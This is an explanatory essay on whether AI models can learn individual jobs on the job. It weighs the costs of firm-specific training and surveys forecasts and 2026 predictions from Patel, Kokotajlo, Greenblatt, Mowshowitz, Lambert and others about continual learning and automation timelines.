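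The cost of a firm-specific role depends on how much practice its local part needs. Suppose the common part of town planning takes a million attempts and serves 10,000 posts, and an office with three planners needs another 1,000 attempts to cover its own customs. At $1 an attempt, each post costs $100 for the common part and $333 for the local part. If an officer has to judge every local attempt, and her time raises the cost to $50 an attempt, the local part costs nearly $17,000 a post. Learning from written corrections takes far fewer attempts than learning from scores alone, so it would save the office more than a cheaper model would.

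The differences between Leeds and Bristol are therefore a problem for Hugh-Jones's opponents mainly in the local part of the job. A model that had learned planning in Leeds would probably keep most of its ability to read drawings, follow a long case and check its work when it moved to Bristol. But until someone in Bristol corrected it, it might send the engineers there traffic counts they didn't want.

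## What forecasters expect, and how their predictions have fared

Whether a model has to learn town planning again in Bristol is part of the broader question of whether AI needs separate practice for each job. If it does, as Hugh-Jones argues, automation will come one occupation at a time. But if one general ability is enough for most jobs, AI could take over many occupations soon after a company builds a capable enough model.

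Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher and a guest on Patel's podcast, said in 2025 that AI should automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, because collecting data on each job is easy enough and worth the money. His colleague Sholto Douglas, also a guest, held a similar view. Patel replied in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He argued that developers could train models to do many separate tasks, but the models would not build up the knowledge of a particular firm that makes an employee useful. Both sides accept that general ability isn't enough, but they disagree about whether developers can collect the missing data in advance or a model has to learn on the job.

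### What job learning adds to a timeline

A forecast for any one occupation needs at least three parts:

date of automation = date when a general learning method exists + time to competence in the job + time for employers to adopt it

Well-known forecasts tend to focus on the general method by which AI systems would learn jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, summarised how it treats job learning in a comment on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. In the scenario, developers add a training run every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. They use a makeshift method in early 2027 and a better one by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo dates these methods but doesn't include a separate delay for each occupation. Steinhardt's estimate of 2,500 years of learning a day also omits such delays, because it counts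 thinking time but not the time spent waiting for results.

Kokotajlo expects the method to come soon because he thinks AI will speed up AI research. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* estimated that if the method is five to fifteen years away at the current pace, a fivefold speed-up from automated research could reduce that to one to three years.

Suppose automated research begins in 2028, when the method is still ten years away at the old pace, and a job takes ten rounds to learn, as in the earlier planning example. The table leaves out adoption.

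| Research still needed in 2028 | Job with daily results | Job with results every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2033 |
| Two years (five times the old pace) | 2030 | 2035 |
| Ten years (the old pace) | 2038 | 2043 |

Faster research brings both jobs forward by eight years. The five-year gap between them stays the same, because the planning committee doesn't meet more often when AI research speeds up. A better method could narrow the gap only by needing fewer rounds or by finding a good substitute for the real votes.

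Patel expects firms to adopt AI workers quickly. In the December essay he calls slow adoption an excuse for what models can't yet do, and says that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately. He argues that an AI worker would be easier to bring into a firm than a person, since it could read the firm's messages and files in minutes. The firm could also avoid the risk of a bad hire by running another copy of a model it already trusted.

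Pathways AI described slower adoption in August 2026. Many large companies were still auditing newer models and had approved nothing later than something like GPT-5.3, a model from early that year. A delay of about half a year adds little to the total time for a job that takes five years to learn, but it is most of the total for one that takes ten days. Most companies also avoided Claude Fable, although it was considerably more capable, because Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. This reluctance to share data could cause a much longer delay, because a firm that won't let a developer store its data for a month is unlikely to let the developer train a model on it.

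### How Patel's forecast has changed

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, an AI video editor would know his preferences and his audience as well after six months as a human editor would.

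He based these dates partly on experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at this work. They improved within a session, especially after he rewrote a paragraph for them, but began the next session no better than before. He saw no obvious way to add lasting learning to language models. Still, he considered seven years a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

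The 2032 date depends more on new ideas than on bigger computers. Patel argues that the computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year and can't keep growing that fast after 2030, because of limits on chips, electricity and money. He therefore expects the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall after 2030.

In the same essay, Patel wrote that if copies of an AI could learn different jobs and pool the results, one AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its learning method. In the December essay he added a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. Patel expected billions of AI systems that could copy and merge their learning "in the next decade or two". He thought AI companies would probably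 release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the problem is a major obstacle. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in November 2025, the two discussed his company's plan to release a model that would still have much to learn and would learn from deployment. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

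By June 2026, Patel had described a way for AIs to learn from deployment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, the developer would train the shared model on what the AI had learned. The model would get better at work close to what it already knew, so it could take on slightly less familiar work the next week. Patel presents this as a possibility, without estimating its probability.

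How close this is depends partly on how much the AI writes. A person's week, at 40,000 tokens a day, is 280,000 tokens, which already fits in a context window. Opus 5, writing nonstop at its standard speed, would produce about 32 million tokens in a week, at least 16 times what today's largest windows can hold.

For some jobs, the weekly verdict also comes too early, before the results are known. A planning officer could approve the AI's reports on Friday, months before the committee votes on them.

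In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August, Patel still treated the method as something to come, but he had become more worried about one company pulling ahead. In December he had expected rivals to copy the first working version quickly. He had also expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning much more than the next thousand. In August he predicted that the company with the best model would attract the most valuable work and improve fastest. He expected customers to find it hard to leave, since changing supplier would be like firing an employee who had spent months getting to know the firm. The two positions are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not the experience the leading model gains on the job.

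### Replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks Patel asks for the wrong thing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he expects systems built on language models to learn continually, though not as people do. He compares the field to aviation, where engineers stopped trying to build a bird and developed the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He argues that models already pick up subtle context very quickly, so larger models with better memory should produce much the same result as human learning.

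Patel responds to the point about scaling by citing an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pieced together published results for OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to produce an improvement as large as a new GPT generation. He had few data points, and this kind of estimate gives little indication of what better training tasks or better memory could add.

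In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would bet against both of Patel's dates. He objects that Patel has invested very little in his AI tools compared with what employers invest in people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency before working independently, and many other employees take years to become worth their pay. Mowshowitz would give a model a large set of edited examples, build special tools for it and retrain it from time to time. He argues that companies seldom do this because a better model will soon arrive anyway, but that the investment would become worthwhile if progress slowed.

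Patel's hundred hours amount to only two and a half working weeks, and he spread them over several tools. But hours spent on a model aren't equivalent to hours spent on a person. A new editor watches what the audience likes and figures out many improvements herself, whereas Patel had to notice each problem with the model and work out how to fix it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, accepts that learning on the job is very useful but doubts that the lack of it is what holds AI back on most tasks. In his Dwarkesh Podcast comment, he wrote that agents still did worse at programming than people who had three hours, usually because the agents were confused or managed their work badly. He thought some ordinary retraining would solve Patel's problems with transcripts and clips, if a company made it into an easy-to-use product.

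Greenblatt also rejects Patel's view that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn. People notice when something went well or badly, often without being told, and adjust, and a model could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each result, but he regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

Greenblatt's argument about programming describes agents in mid-2025, and their general ability has since risen quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time. By early March, the forecast was clearly too low. As lack of general ability causes fewer failures, a larger share of the remaining ones should come from not knowing the particular workplace. Greenblatt may therefore have been right about 2025, but the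 limit he described may matter less each year.

### Predictions for 2026

Douglas made the boldest forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Early that year, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* noted that no leading model could learn from experience by changing its weights. In August Pathways AI wrote that continual learning still consisted entirely of text files and the software that puts them into a model's context window, though Cursor was already updating its models' weights from live use. But Cursor's models learn the same thing from all their users, which falls well short of how an employee learns the workings of one office.

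On this evidence, the prediction looks wrong if "satisfying" means anything close to human learning. It was also too vague to judge clearly, since a developer who considers good notes satisfying could claim it came true.

New companies have formed to work on the problem. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, whose founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their method. These founders are describing their own plans, so their statements are limited evidence that a solution is close.

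Douglas and Bricken also expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do her taxes. It would search her email and purchases, write to people for missing invoices, decide which expenses to claim, ask her about doubtful cases and file the return. The professional exam described earlier gives some indication of how well AI does long work like this. The best agent completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so an AI seems unlikely to do a complicated tax return reliably.

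Patel had doubted the tax forecast because an AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replied that most of the work splits into short steps that a developer can check and practise separately. The AI then has to be extremely reliable at each step. If a return takes 200 actions and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each action right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 13 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent it will succeed in 82 percent, and at 99.99 percent in 98 percent.

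The tax forecast may have failed, but Mowshowitz was more accurate about training, as computer use turned out to be easier to train than Patel feared. In 2025 Patel doubted that models would soon be able to build enough artificial software to practise on. A year later, Wang, Lu and colleagues had AI agents build such software, and practising on it made the models better at using real programs.

Patel's own prediction for 2026, that an AI company would release something called continual learning, is hard to judge. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer fit the idea, but Cursor calls them real-time reinforcement learning, and Patel seems to have had the largest companies in mind. Leaked code from Anthropic's programming agent mentioned a feature called dreaming, though Patel guessed that it would only write notes. Cursor's updates, which produce a new version every five hours, are already more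 frequent than the weekly and daily training runs in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's updates gradually teach a general model many kinds of work.

Lambert expected that memory would start to seem "magical" within 18 months, a period that ends around the turn of 2027. In August, Pathways AI found that Claude's memory still routinely brought up irrelevant facts, such as when it connected a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

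Other remarks can't be scored because they gave no date. In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought a solution was "three or four or five" important papers away. A small play-money market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, did have written criteria, and its traders gave a 40 percent chance in October 2025. A "yes" required a new idea that worked in general language models, so neither ordinary scaling nor a promising paper would count. But better learning within the context window would count, so a "yes" would not mean that a model could carry its lessons from one year to the next.

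### Where the forecasters disagree

Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance that AI will learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel does. They differ mostly in what they expect from automated research. People have tried for most of a century to build a system that learns as well as a child, and Patel finds it implausible that AI researchers who lack that ability will discover how. The commenter on his December essay answers that the AI wouldn't need it, because human researchers would make the same discovery sooner if AI could write all their code and help interpret experiments. This seems the stronger argument if coding takes up most of the researchers' time. It is weaker if they are short of ideas, or if each experiment requires months of deployment in real workplaces.

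Forecasters also disagree about whether models can learn through the context window instead of through changes to their weights. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a commenter argues that a language model can build on everything it has already written, so a long enough context could support continual learning, especially after reinforcement learning. Pathways AI doubts that this will be enough for tacit knowledge. Even careful, structured interviews usually fail to put most of what experts know into words. But notes kept in the context window have a commercial advantage over trained weights, because a firm can give the same notes to Claude and ChatGPT but would have to pay each supplier for separate training. Some firms may therefore keep using notes even after a better method exists.

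Greenblatt raises the question of how much computation human-like learning would require. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and expects training runs of 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model could learn as efficiently as the best human learners, using no more computation than a brain, a single training run would give it thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt infers that models will either learn less from each experience than people do, or need much more computation to learn as much. He therefore expects AI companies to automate their own research before their models match the best people at learning on the job. Until then, the companies would make up for inefficient learning with more data and many practice tasks.

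The cost of running separate models may determine who benefits first. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A bank with thousands of employees could give its own model enough work to run it cheaply, but an office with three planners would have too little work and would need to share a model with other offices or use notes and small adapters instead.
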